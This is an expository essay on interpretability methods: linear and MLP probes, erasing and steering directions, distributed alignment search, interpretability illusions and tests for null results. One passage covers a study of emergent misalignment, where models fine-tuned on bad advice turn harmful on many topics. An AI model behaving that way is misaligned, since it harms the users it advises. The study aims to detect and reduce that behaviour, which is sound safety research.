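In *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, Malik and ElSherief (2026) studied what remains in a model's activations after removing everything a linear probe can read. They ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with and without an instruction to adopt a persona, such as an assistant that uses emoji or one that refuses to answer. They trained a linear probe to detect the instruction, removed the probe's direction from the activations, and repeated this until a new probe performed close to chance. This took 18 to 23 directions for each of the six personas.

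On the remaining activations, linear probes were 49% to 55% accurate, MLPs 63% to 77% and a kernel method 73% to 79%, so a substantial non-linear trace had survived. That doesn't mean the model had a non-linear code for the persona to begin with. Removing directions brings the averages of the two classes together, but the classes can still differ in spread, which a non-linear probe can detect. The inputs also differed by a written instruction, which may leave many traces that the model never uses. Malik and ElSherief could steer the model's behaviour about equally well with directions found by MLPs as with those found by linear probes, except that MLPs were about 50% better at strengthening a persona that answers in Chinese.

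### What a gap between the probes supports

Part of the disagreement is about what "represent" means. If a network represents everything that its activations contain, the strongest probe is the right choice, but then even an untrained network represents almost every property of its input. If representing a concept means having already computed it in a form that the next layer can easily use, a simple probe gives better evidence. Researchers can test whether a particular network has computed a particular concept, but no experiment can show which definition is right.

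If an MLP clearly beats a well-trained linear probe on new data, the activations contain information that the linear probe can't extract. We can infer little about the reason from the size of the gap, which was large both for the disc colours in Othello-GPT, where the MLP probably combined the information itself, and in the BlueDot puzzle, where the network used a non-linear code.

If a linear and a non-linear probe both do well, there is no reason to assume the model represents the concept non-linearly, although even the linear probe may be adding up simpler features. If both do badly, there may be too little data. In Hai and Li's experiments with 300 samples, non-linear probes often missed signals that linear ones found. If both fail even with far more data, that shows only that probes of that size could not learn to read the concept, because the activations almost always contain enough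 information to recover the input.

To find out whether an MLP probe is combining features, researchers can train linear probes for the likely features and check whether a simple formula based on their scores matches the MLP's output, including on examples the MLP gets wrong. They can also probe later layers. In the multiplication network, a linear probe would become accurate at the layer where the network multiplies the digits, and an MLP probe that succeeded before that layer would probably be combining the digits itself.

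These tests are not always conclusive. In the BlueDot network, squaring the score along the "food" direction detected "country" almost as well as the MLP did. Judged by the test of ingredients alone, this would look like a probe computing a new concept from an existing feature. It counts as the network's own representation because the later layers recover "country" from the same activations. The decisive evidence is therefore how the rest of the network uses the information, which no probe measures.

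## Can interventions on the model settle the question?

No probe can show whether a network uses the information it contains, so many researchers also intervene on its activations. Lampinen and colleagues call a pattern of activity a representation only if researchers can reliably decode information from it and changing the pattern changes behaviour accordingly. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) add that a representation must be able to be wrong. Othello-GPT meets all these conditions, since probes can decode the board from its activations and editing that encoded board makes the model predict moves for the wrong position.

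Interventions work well for detecting information that a network contains but does not use. It is much less clear that they can show whether a network encodes a concept linearly.

### Erasing a direction

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, remove a property from the activations and observe what happens to the network's predictions. The simplest way to do this is to take the direction w of a linear probe, scaled to length 1, and subtract each activation's component along it:

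x′ = x − (w·x)w

Once the researcher removes the probe's direction from the activations, the probe gives every input the same score. As in the experiment with personas, the researcher keeps training new linear probes and removing their directions until new probes do no better than chance. The researcher then runs the rest of the network on what is left. If its predictions get worse, the network probably used something the researcher removed. Removing any directions can do some damage, so a fair test compares the result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

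Elazar's team intervened on BERT, for example by erasing part-of-speech information before the layer that predicts words. They found that high probe accuracy for a property does not mean that the model uses that property for its predictions.

Erasure is less helpful after a linear probe has failed, because there is no direction to erase. In the BlueDot network, erasing the "food" direction instead would set every text's position along it to zero. Positions near zero indicate a country, so the later layers might then detect a country in every text. Erasure can also leave non-linear traces, as it did with the personas, so unchanged predictions do not prove that the network does not use a property.

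### Adding a direction

A researcher can also push the activation along a direction v:

x′ = x + αv

The number α sets how far the intervention moves the activation along the direction. If the output changes as predicted, the network responds to this direction. Nanda's team used this method to change discs in Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board.

Lampinen and colleagues warn that a strong push on one feature can overwhelm the contributions of others. A researcher may then mistake one of several mechanisms behind a behaviour for the only one. Interventions are also subject to the streetlight effect (searching where it is easiest to look), because researchers tend to choose their directions using PCA, regression or clustering.

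Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, give the clearest case of information that a probe can read but the model does not use. They trained Othello models of different sizes and edited their activations using linear probes. At a given point in a game, they picked two possible moves and ran the network on the second. They then changed the activation so that the probe decoded the board that the first move would have produced, and checked whether the network's next-move scores matched those it gives after the first move.

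In the eight-layer model, the edit worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Editing the last two layers had no effect on the next move, although linear probes there were 99.5% accurate. The smallest one-layer model made legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe read its board about as accurately as it did from the first layer of the larger model (90.8%). Yet editing the board in one-layer models did not change their moves in the expected way, whereas a model with four layers and a single attention head did use its board.

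Timing may explain part of this. After the last layer, only a rescaling and a linear formula remain, and these can't compute which moves are legal, because legality depends on combinations of discs along a line. By then the network may already have computed its moves in some other way. A failed edit is also weaker evidence than a successful one. Many different activations produce the same probe reading, and the network might have responded to one that Hazineh's team did not try.

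### Swapping a subspace between two inputs

Distributed alignment search (DAS) tests whether a network follows a particular algorithm. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced it. It works as follows:

1. Propose an algorithm with an intermediate variable, such as whether two objects are the same.
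2. Run the network on two inputs, called the base and the source, and record both activations at one layer.
3. Rotate both activations, replace the first k coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotate the result back and let the network finish.
4. Work out what the algorithm would output if its variable took the value from the source and everything else came from the base.
5. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent so that the two outputs agree more often, without changing the network's weights.

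Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the outputs agree. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that a perfect score for every variable means all possible interventions have the same effect in the network and the algorithm.

Geiger and Wu's team illustrate the method with a network that computes whether two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are both 1. It has two neurons:

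h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is positive, which happens only for the input (1, 1). The proposed algorithm stores x₁ and x₂ as separate variables and then combines them. Does the first neuron store x₁?

There are four possible inputs and therefore 16 pairs of base and source. After a swap of the first variable, the algorithm answers "true" if the source has x₁ = 1 and the base has x₂ = 1. This is the case for four pairs:

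| Base | Source | Network's score after swapping h₁ | Score after swapping the rotated coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | −0.26 | +0.08 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | +0.42 | +0.08 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | +0.08 | +0.08 |

For the other 12 pairs, both kinds of swap correctly give "false". Swapping the neuron therefore fails for one of the 16 pairs, an accuracy of 94%. The two neurons are the two inputs rotated by 20°, and rotating them back gives the coordinate 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂, which equals x₁. Swapping this coordinate gives the right answer for all 16 pairs.

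The example also shows why a score needs a baseline. A network that answered "false" after every swap would still score 75%.

In a larger test, Geiger and Wu's team trained a network to compare two pairs of objects and answer "true" if both pairs matched or neither did. At the first layer, DAS found separate subspaces for the two comparisons, with an accuracy of up to 100%. Alignments with individual neurons reached at most 73%. When the proposed variable was the identity of the first object, DAS stayed near 50%, which is chance. On untrained networks, DAS scored no better than chance when the networks were small, but it did better when the hidden layer was far larger than the input, because a larger layer has more random structure for DAS to use.

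Even a perfect score does not show that the network has already computed the variable. The team also studied a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, using sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". At layer 9, DAS found a subspace that behaved exactly like the relation between the two words. But a second rotation could split this subspace into parts that stored the identities of the words, with 98% accuracy. The layer held the information needed to compute the relation, much like the layers in which an MLP probe can compute a concept from simpler features. In the network that compared objects, the same test scored only 51%, so the subspace there did not simply store the objects.

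### Any algorithm fits if the map is unrestricted

Distributed alignment search (DAS) rotates the activations, so it can only find a variable that is encoded in its own linear subspace. The definition of interchange intervention accuracy does not require a rotation. A researcher could apply any invertible function to the activations, swap some of the resulting coordinates and then apply the inverse.

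Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this freedom makes the test trivial. If there are no limits on the map, then for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some map aligns the two perfectly. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
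- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

One such map turns each activation into a code with two parts, the value of the algorithm's variable and an identifier for the input. The intervention swaps the variable's value between two inputs. If the value is the same for both, nothing changes, and the network gives its usual correct answer. If the values differ, the swap creates a code that no real input produces, so the map can send it to any activation, including one that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The map then carries out the whole algorithm, and the network only has to be able to produce each output.

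A map like this may be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and Minder's team tried to learn one. They first repeated the comparison of two pairs of objects, replacing the rotation with reversible neural networks. Rotations scored much lower at the third layer than at the first, but non-linear maps scored close to 100% at every layer. On an untrained network, the most complex map still scored over 80%.

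The next experiments used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben met at a café, and Ben gave a book to", where the answer is Anna. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order in which the names appear. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task, but non-linear maps reached 100% on untrained models of every size.

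The largest model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect before and throughout training. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy.

The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so the experiments on the untrained models show the problem in cases the proof does not cover. One result went the other way, with even non-linear maps staying near 50% for the algorithm that stores the first object's identity. Sutter and Minder's team attribute this to the maps' limited capacity, since the activations did seem to contain that identity.

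### Why the assumption of linearity returns

When a linear probe for a concept fails, a researcher may try an intervention to find out whether the network encodes the concept non-linearly. If distributed alignment search (DAS) with rotations also fails, the researcher has learned little, because the network may lack the concept or encode it non-linearly. Success with a very flexible map is hardly informative either, because such a map can succeed on an untrained network. To get a useful answer, the researcher has to restrict the map beforehand, but the right restriction depends on how the network encodes concepts, which is what the researcher wanted to find out.

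Sutter and Minder's team call this the non-linear representation dilemma and compare it to the dispute over how complex a probe should be. They find it natural to trust the linear maps, whose scores follow what the model has learned, but say they can't justify this formally. The linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task.

However, DAS relies on a weaker assumption than a linear probe does. The variable must occupy a flat subspace, but a threshold does not have to separate its values there. In the BlueDot network, swapping the position along the "food" direction should transfer whether a text mentions a country, even though no linear probe can detect country mentions. The swap would also transfer whether the text mentions food, so it would fail as a test of "country" alone whenever the two texts differed on food.

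A researcher can also compare maps of different complexity. In the largest Pythia model, maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training, while the eight-layer map succeeded from the start. If a simple map works on a trained network and fails on an untrained copy, training has made the variable easier to find. The comparison does not remove the dilemma, because the researcher still has to decide how much complexity is too much.

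### Replies about generalisation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem. They relate it to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that almost any physical system implements almost any computation if implementation is defined loosely. They think a network may implement an algorithm in this minimal sense even if the algorithm explains little about the network. A good explanation also predicts what the network will do with new inputs.

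They give the example of a child who sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces and can tell whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching items or both contain different items. If the child does this by comparing the items within each pair and then comparing the results, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces. A map that follows the network's own way of storing "same" and "different" should therefore place the arrows correctly, whereas a map that depends on a list of known inputs makes no prediction about them.

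Experiments by Sutter and Minder's team partly support this reply. When they trained a non-linear map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on other names, its accuracy was low. But their maps generalised to new examples of the kind they were trained on, so an ordinary held-out set would not have exposed the problem. To expose it, the test inputs have to differ from the training inputs in a way that should not matter to the algorithm.

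This lets us test a non-linear map without assuming that the code is linear. If a curved map learned from some names also worked for unfamiliar ones, that would be evidence for a non-linear code. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the map might have needed more data. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the right limits on the map to depend on the type of system and the task, so they offer no general rule. They wrote in 2025 that nobody had found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model.

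### Linear swaps that work for the wrong reason

Allowing only linear maps does not solve everything. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues argued that a swap can succeed through neurons that play no part in the network's normal computation. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, restate their example, a network that copies a number x using three neurons:

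h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, with activations (h₁, h₂, h₃) of (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping h₃ changes the output to 5, which is correct. Swapping along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ instead moves the base activations to (3, 2, 1). The output, 2h₂ + h₃, is again 5, even though h₁ never affects the output and h₂ is always zero without intervention. Makelov's team called such cases "interpretability illusions".

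To detect illusory directions, Makelov's team removed the part of the direction that the output weights ignore and checked whether the swap still worked. Wu and colleagues applied this test to h₃, which Makelov's team considered genuine, and the output rose to only 1.8 instead of 5. By the same calculation, the supposedly illusory direction gives 2.6, more than the genuine one. According to Wu and colleagues, Makelov's team also rescaled the remaining part to length 1. In this example, rescaling restores an output of 5 for both directions, so the test can't distinguish them.

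Wu and colleagues argue that activations naturally vary in directions that the next layer ignores, so genuine features will usually have a component there too. They also doubt the evidence from real models, because the swaps that Makelov's team made inside GPT-2's MLP layers had an interchange intervention accuracy of at most 4.2%, while GPT-2 itself solved the task with the two names 91.6% of the time. Makelov's team relied on a different measure, based on how far a swap narrowed the gap between the scores of the two names. Atticus Geiger, one of the inventors of DAS, co-wrote both the reply and the published version of Makelov's paper.

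The reply shows that the test is unreliable, but not that the halfway direction explains how the network copies a number. The swap produced the activation (3, 2, 1), which no input can produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem. Checking whether edited activations resemble ordinary ones is a sensible precaution.

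*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) describes a related failure that can occur without a dormant neuron. The paper distinguishes between a direction that separates the inputs and one that changes the output. A linear map can join the two even if the network never connects them.

Suppose one coordinate is −3 for a sentence about a man and +3 for a sentence about a woman, and nothing later in the network uses it. A second coordinate makes the next verb plural when it is positive, and it is −1 for both sentences because their subjects are singular. If a researcher replaces the first sentence's component along the diagonal between the two axes with the second sentence's component, the first sentence moves from (−3, −1) to (0, 2) and gets a plural verb. The researcher could then wrongly conclude that the network uses gender to choose between "is" and "are".

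Sutter and Yao's team produced this effect in Pythia-1B with a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. Rotations alone had a weaker effect. They then used the same method on a more plausible feature, the carried 1 in two-digit addition. If the base is 27 + 64 and the source is a sum without a carry, a successful swap changes the answer from 91 to 81. They found a feature in Llama-3.1-8B that behaved this way.

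Two observations suggest that the model does not normally use this feature. First, in the plane that the method found, the direction that separated sums with and without a carry was at right angles to the one that changed the answer. By contrast, for the grammatical number of a subject, which is a genuine feature, ordinary sentences already lay in the region that produced their verb. Second, deleting both dimensions of the plane lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. The deletion result isn't conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

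Testing on new inputs may not expose such a feature, because both directions and the false link between them could also work on unfamiliar sentences. Combining a swap with erasure is more informative, since the swap tests whether a subspace can control the output and erasure tests whether the output depends on it.

### Computing with encrypted activations

Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption to show how much a network's computation could differ from the visible structure of its activations. This encryption lets a computer calculate with data without decrypting it. Each step produces an encrypted result, which decrypts to the same answer the ordinary calculation would give.

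A simplified version of a scheme that van Dijk and colleagues published in 2010 hides a single bit m, which is 0 or 1, in the number

c = m + 2r + pq

Here p is a secret odd number, and r and q are random, with r small. You decrypt c by dividing it by p and checking whether the remainder is odd (1) or even (0). With p = 101, the number 714 encrypts a 1, because its remainder is 7, and 509 encrypts a 0, because its remainder is 4. Their sum is 1,223, with a remainder of 11, which is odd. Their product is 363,426, with a remainder of 28, which is even. Adding the encrypted numbers computes the exclusive-or of the bits, and multiplying them computes their AND. These two operations, together with a constant 1, are enough to build any logical circuit, as long as the remainders don't grow too large.

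A network that worked like this could follow a systematic algorithm, but its activations would look meaningless. Since q is random, no threshold on c separates the zeros from the ones, and a plot would show a single cloud. Adding a fixed direction would not reliably turn a 0 into a 1 either.

Swapping could still work if the network kept each encrypted bit in its own neuron and used the same p for every input. Copying that neuron's value from one run to another would then transfer the bit, even if the researcher couldn't decrypt it. But if the network mixed several encrypted bits non-linearly, a rotation wouldn't isolate one of them. The researcher would need the kind of flexible map that can also succeed on an untrained network.

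Nobody has suggested that ordinary training produces encrypted activations. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical purposes, which Lampinen and colleagues take as a hint that practical constraints push both brains and artificial networks towards simpler formats.

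## How to trace a failed probe to its cause

Researchers disagree about whether a failed probe can be evidence that a model lacks the information. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which proposes standards of evidence for claims about a model's inner workings, holds that a negative result supports only the verdict "not established". The information might lie in another subspace, a non-linear code or untested components, and no study can check them all. By contrast, *Representation in large language models* (2025) treats the failure of every attempted probe as strong evidence that the information is absent, although later work could overturn that conclusion.

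Sion (2026) accepts in *Before the Choice* that a failed search doesn't show that something is absent, but adds that a null result from a sensitive enough experiment must be able to count against a specific hypothesis, or no experiment could refute one.

Much of the disagreement disappears when the hypothesis is as narrow as the claims Lee and colleagues call for. If a probe at layer 15 would almost certainly have found a linear signal of a certain strength, its failure is evidence against a signal that strong at that layer. The researcher must first rule out faults in the plot, the probe and the data.

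### What each explanation predicts

Five tests can help tell the explanations apart. The first three tests in the table use a linear probe, and the last two rows cover the two versions of "the model is the reason".

| Explanation | Probe the full space | Add data or plant a signal | Relabel or split the data | Compare an MLP with its random-network baseline | Intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
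| Projection | Succeeds | Already succeeds | Succeeds with the original labels | MLP does little better than the linear probe | Moving along the probe's direction changes the output, if the network uses the concept |
| Probe | Fails | Misses the planted signal, or improves with more data or better settings | Still fails | MLP may fail too | Only a repaired probe's direction works |
| Data | Fails | Finds the planted signal, but more of the same data barely helps | Succeeds with suitable labels or within a subset | MLP may beat its baseline by combining features | Edits have the effects that the new labels predict |
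| Non-linear code | Fails | Finds the planted signal, but more data barely helps | Usually fails | MLP beats the linear probe and its baseline | Swapping part of the activation works better than adding a fixed direction |
| Concept missing at this layer | Fails | Finds the planted signal, but more data doesn't help | Fails | MLP does no better than its baseline | No simple edit changes the output as the concept predicts |

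Probing the full space comes first because it costs almost nothing and can end the search at once.

Planting a signal also takes little work, since it changes only the stored activations and needs no new labels. It should come before relabelling, because a probe that can't find a planted signal will probably fail with the right labels too. Collecting more real examples takes more work, but the sample has to be large enough to meet Hai and Li's detection threshold anyway.

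Relabelling takes more thought than computing time, because the researcher has to work out which distinctions the network needs for its task. It should come before the MLP comparison, because an MLP can beat its random-network baseline either by reading a non-linear code or by combining linear features, as one probably did with the disc colours in Othello-GPT. If no sensible labels work, the MLP comparison can help distinguish a non-linear code from a missing concept.

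Interventions are the only test of whether the network uses the information, but they come last because the network has to run again for every edit and the researcher needs a hypothesis about what to edit. Computing is rarely the main cost of the other tests. Sion's three rounds of experiments, which included no interventions, cost about $4.24 in total on a model with 31 billion parameters.

### Planting a known signal

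To plant a signal, a researcher picks a random direction v of length 1 and measures the standard deviation σ of the activations along it. Every positive example then moves by ασ in that direction and every negative example by ασ in the opposite one:

x′ = x ± ασv

The researcher retrains the probe from scratch and checks whether it detects the signal. Repeating this for several signal strengths α shows how strong the signal must be for the probe to detect it.

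For example, take the film reviews from the beginning, with 4,096 dimensions and 200 held-out reviews, and suppose the noise is independent and equally large in every direction. A difference-of-means probe would reach approximately these AUCs:

| α | Direction known | 800 training reviews | 8,000 training reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

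With 200 held-out reviews, chance AUCs have a standard deviation of about 0.04, so an AUC of 0.56 would be hard to distinguish from guessing. A signal that could give an AUC of 0.76 would therefore look like no signal if the researcher trained on only 800 reviews.

Planting a known signal can show how little a null result excludes. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) reports that several descriptors of networks in training did no better than a placebo. When the researchers planted a signal, they could detect it reliably only once its strength reached 0.710, about 7.7 times the 0.092 measured for the real descriptors. The null result is therefore evidence against strong signals of the planted kind, and the paper makes no claim about weaker ones.

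A sensitivity check also needs runs with no planted signal. In *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026), one way of comparing probes detected a planted signal in 16 of 20 runs, but it also reported a signal in 11 of 20 runs on pure noise. A stricter comparison gave no false alarms, but it missed a weak signal of about 0.005 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits) in all 20 runs. A third method, a conditional test, detected the weak signal in 11 of 20 runs with no false alarms.

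Planting a signal in the activations tests the probe, but not earlier choices such as the layer and the token. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which studies what language models can report about their own computation, therefore also uses a model already trained to make such reports. If the method had failed on this known positive, its failures on other models would have been weak evidence about those models.

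### A probe that could not read the prompt

Sion wanted to know whether a language model that chooses between two paths also represents where the path it doesn't choose leads. Each prompt described a small map by listing which places lead to which, with rewards at the ends, and the model had to answer A or B. Three models did poorly, so Sion used a fourth, Gemma-4-31B-it. It chose correctly on all 60 maps with short paths and on 48 of 60 with longer ones. If the model had been guessing, a failed probe would have been hard to interpret.

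The probe had to pick the second place on the path not taken from six candidates. It gave each candidate c the score

score = zᵀM e(c)

Here z is the activation just before the answer, e(c) is the model's fixed embedding of the candidate's label, and M is a matrix the probe learns. Sion tested the probe on pairs of maps with the same best choice but different abandoned paths, and counted a success only if the probe was right on both. Guessing independently on each map would succeed in 1 of 36 pairs, or 2.8%.

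Sion preregistered the method and the criterion for success, and looked at the sealed test data only once. The probe succeeded on 2.0% of 293 pairs from 200 families of related maps. A simple classifier that used seven features of the text and the model's choice, but no activations, succeeded on 19.5%.

To find out whether the activations or the probe was at fault, Sion gave the same kind of probe an easier task, identifying the first place on the path that the model did choose, which the prompt states outright. The probe again did hardly better than chance, although ordinary linear probes decoded the model's choice with 97% to 100% accuracy. The probe was therefore at fault, as it couldn't connect the embeddings, which were arbitrary labels from outside the prompt, to the activations.

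Sion then replaced the fixed embeddings with the activations at the points where the labels occur in the prompt. The probe succeeded in up to 69% of pairs, but this exposed a fault in the data. Only two places were two steps away, one on each path, so a probe that identified the place on the chosen path could find the other by elimination. A control that used elimination in this way succeeded in 82% of pairs.

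The next set of maps removed this shortcut. The path not taken now forked, with one branch leading to a reward and the other to a dead end, and the two maps in each pair swapped which branch led to the reward. In the main condition, the rules that differed between the maps came after both candidate labels in the prompt. This model's activations at a token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the activations at the labels were identical in both maps. A decoder that used only those activations and the model's choice would give the same answer for both maps and be wrong on at least one, so its accuracy couldn't exceed 50%.

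Sion also corrected the chance level before collecting these activations. The original plan required the right answer on both maps, with chance set at 25%. But a probe that always gives opposite answers to the two maps can get both right half the time without any information about the path. In a simulation, such a probe passed under the original rule every time. Sion switched to accuracy on single maps, where chance is 50%.

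At first, the probe failed a positive control. It identified the first place on the chosen path from 12 candidates with 39.9% accuracy, below the 80% Sion required. Sion classed the result for the path not taken as inconclusive, then added data and chose a better layer. Accuracy on the control rose to 88.6%, and the probe identified how the chosen path continued with 75.6% accuracy. For the path not taken, its accuracy was 52.1%, not significantly better than chance (p = 0.18).

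The probe therefore caused the original failure, but the repaired probe still didn't find the signal. The 95% interval runs from 48.0% to 55.7%, so a weak signal remains possible. When the differing rules came before the labels, the probe reached 70.3%, compared with 51.7% for the best control, so in some prompts the activations can contain readable information about the abandoned path. Sion considered the result exploratory and did not run a final test. Even with 600 families, that test would have had only about a 35% chance of detecting an effect of two percentage points.

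### A relation that disappears from the summary

Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, used an MLP to investigate a null result in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. CLIP summarises a caption in the activation of a special token at the end. Garg and Shani trained linear probes to identify which of 16 spatial relations, such as "on" or "behind", a caption contained. They then replaced the relation in held-out captions and measured how often the probes identified the new one. They subtracted the chance rate, so a score of 0 is chance level and 0.938 is the maximum.

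CLIP's last layer scored 0.066, while a linear probe given only a count of the words in each caption scored 0.359. For colours, the same comparison gave 0.292 and 0.359, so the method could detect a concept that the summary preserved.

Garg and Shani then repeated the test with an MLP:

| Input to the probe | Linear probe | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 | 0.045 | 0.214 |
| Layer 4 | 0.111 | 0.177 |
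| Layer 10 | 0.057 | 0.053 |
| Layer 12 (last) | 0.066 | 0.086 |
| Word counts | 0.359 | 0.218 |

Neither probe reached 0.359 at any layer, and they concluded that the summary had lost the relation rather than encoding it non-linearly. The evidence for this is good in the late layers but weak in the early ones. The 0.359 comes from a linear probe, while the MLP scored only 0.218 on word counts, almost the same as it scored at layer 2. An MLP is fairly compared only with another MLP, and by that standard the relation is still there at layer 2 and mostly gone by layer 10.

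The model still encodes the relation, since probes on the relation word's own tokens scored 0.930 at the last layer. The information doesn't reach the summary, so a null result there doesn't show whether other tokens carry it.

The labels and captions also lowered the score. Merging near-synonyms such as "on" and "on top of" raised CLIP's score from 0.066 to 0.227, or from 18% to 60% of the score from word counts. Most captions contained five sentences, and using only the sentence with the relation raised the score to 0.487, or 52% of the score from word counts. Some information about relations evidently remains in the summary, since CLIP also picked the right caption 69% of the time in a benchmark where the wrong one contained a different relation.

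### How small an effect a null result can exclude

An equivalence test requires evidence that an effect is small, not just a score near chance. The researcher sets an upper and a lower limit at the smallest effect that would matter in each direction, then tests whether the true effect is significantly below the upper limit and significantly above the lower one. *Motivated Reasoning and Blame* (2020), a study of blame during the COVID-19 pandemic, describes this procedure. At the usual 5% level, this means checking whether a 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the limits.

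Suppose a researcher decides that an AUC between 0.45 and 0.55 is too close to chance to matter. With 300 held-out examples, an AUC of 0.50 has a 90% interval from about 0.445 to 0.555, so even a score of exactly 0.50 would fail the equivalence test. With 1,000 examples, the interval shrinks to between 0.47 and 0.53, and the researcher can rule out an AUC outside the chosen range for this probe. If the true AUC is 0.50, the researcher needs about 1,140 examples to have an 80% chance of passing the test.

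The researcher has to choose the limits in advance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) instead calculates the narrowest limits that its data would satisfy. In one comparison, the estimate was −0.082 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.21, which gives limits of ±0.427 (0.082 + 1.645 × 0.21). The paper calls this an exclusion bound because nobody had decided beforehand that smaller effects were unimportant, and it treats the comparison as inconclusive. Sion's upper limit of 55.7% is a similar bound.

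Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, set the limits in advance at ±0.4 standard deviations. Nadaf studied models that become harmful on many topics after training on bad advice about one, and tested whether editing a model's weights could reduce this tendency more than it reduced the model's ability to portray a bad adviser. Weight editing is an intervention, not a linear probe, but the same reasoning applies to both.

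The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.334 to 0.139 standard deviations, within the limits, so Nadaf could exclude a difference of 0.4 or more, but not a smaller one.

That conclusion depends on treating the 195 test items as independent, but they are variants of only 75 prompts. Counting prompts instead would raise the smallest effect the study could reliably detect from 0.335 to about 0.54 standard deviations, above the chosen limit. Nadaf reports that the interval then extends beyond the limits, so the result is only a failure to find a difference. The same problem arises in probing studies that generate many sentences from a few templates.

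A planted control makes another null result in Nadaf's study more convincing. Nadaf looked for directions in which the model's weights could change a lot with little effect on the loss. Near an ordinary minimum, the loss grows with the square of the distance, so the exponent is 2. An unusually flat direction would have a higher exponent. The measured exponents were all within about 0.002 of 2, while a planted direction with an exponent of 4 gave 4.00, so the method would have detected a direction that flat.

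### Several causes at once

The table of predictions assumes that only one thing is wrong, but several things can be wrong at once. In Sion's first experiment, the probe was faulty and the task allowed elimination. CLIP did lose spatial relations, but synonyms and long captions made the loss look worse than it was.

A researcher who tests one repair at a time can miss faults that occur together. Suppose a study has the wrong labels and too few examples. Neither adding examples nor relabelling the original sample helps on its own, because the other fault remains. Someone who undoes the first repair before trying the second would conclude that neither the labels nor the sample size was the problem. It is safer to keep each repair that might be needed while trying the next, or to test every combination, although that takes four runs for two possible repairs and 32 for five.

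### Codes that nobody has tested

Finding a planted signal shows only that the probe can find signals of the same kind. To check an MLP, a researcher could plant a non-linear signal by moving positive examples close to zero along some direction and negative examples far from zero on both sides, as in the BlueDot network. If the MLP finds this signal but can't find the concept in the original activations, they are unlikely to encode the concept in that form at that strength.

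This process can't exclude every code, because for any finite set of probes, someone could design a code that none of them can decode. Most practical probes would fail on the encrypted activations described earlier.

A concept can affect a network's output only if the remaining layers can use the form in which it is encoded. A probe with the same structure as those layers could therefore, in principle, read any distinction that affects the output. But training might not find the right weights, and a probe that powerful could also compute the concept on its own from the input.
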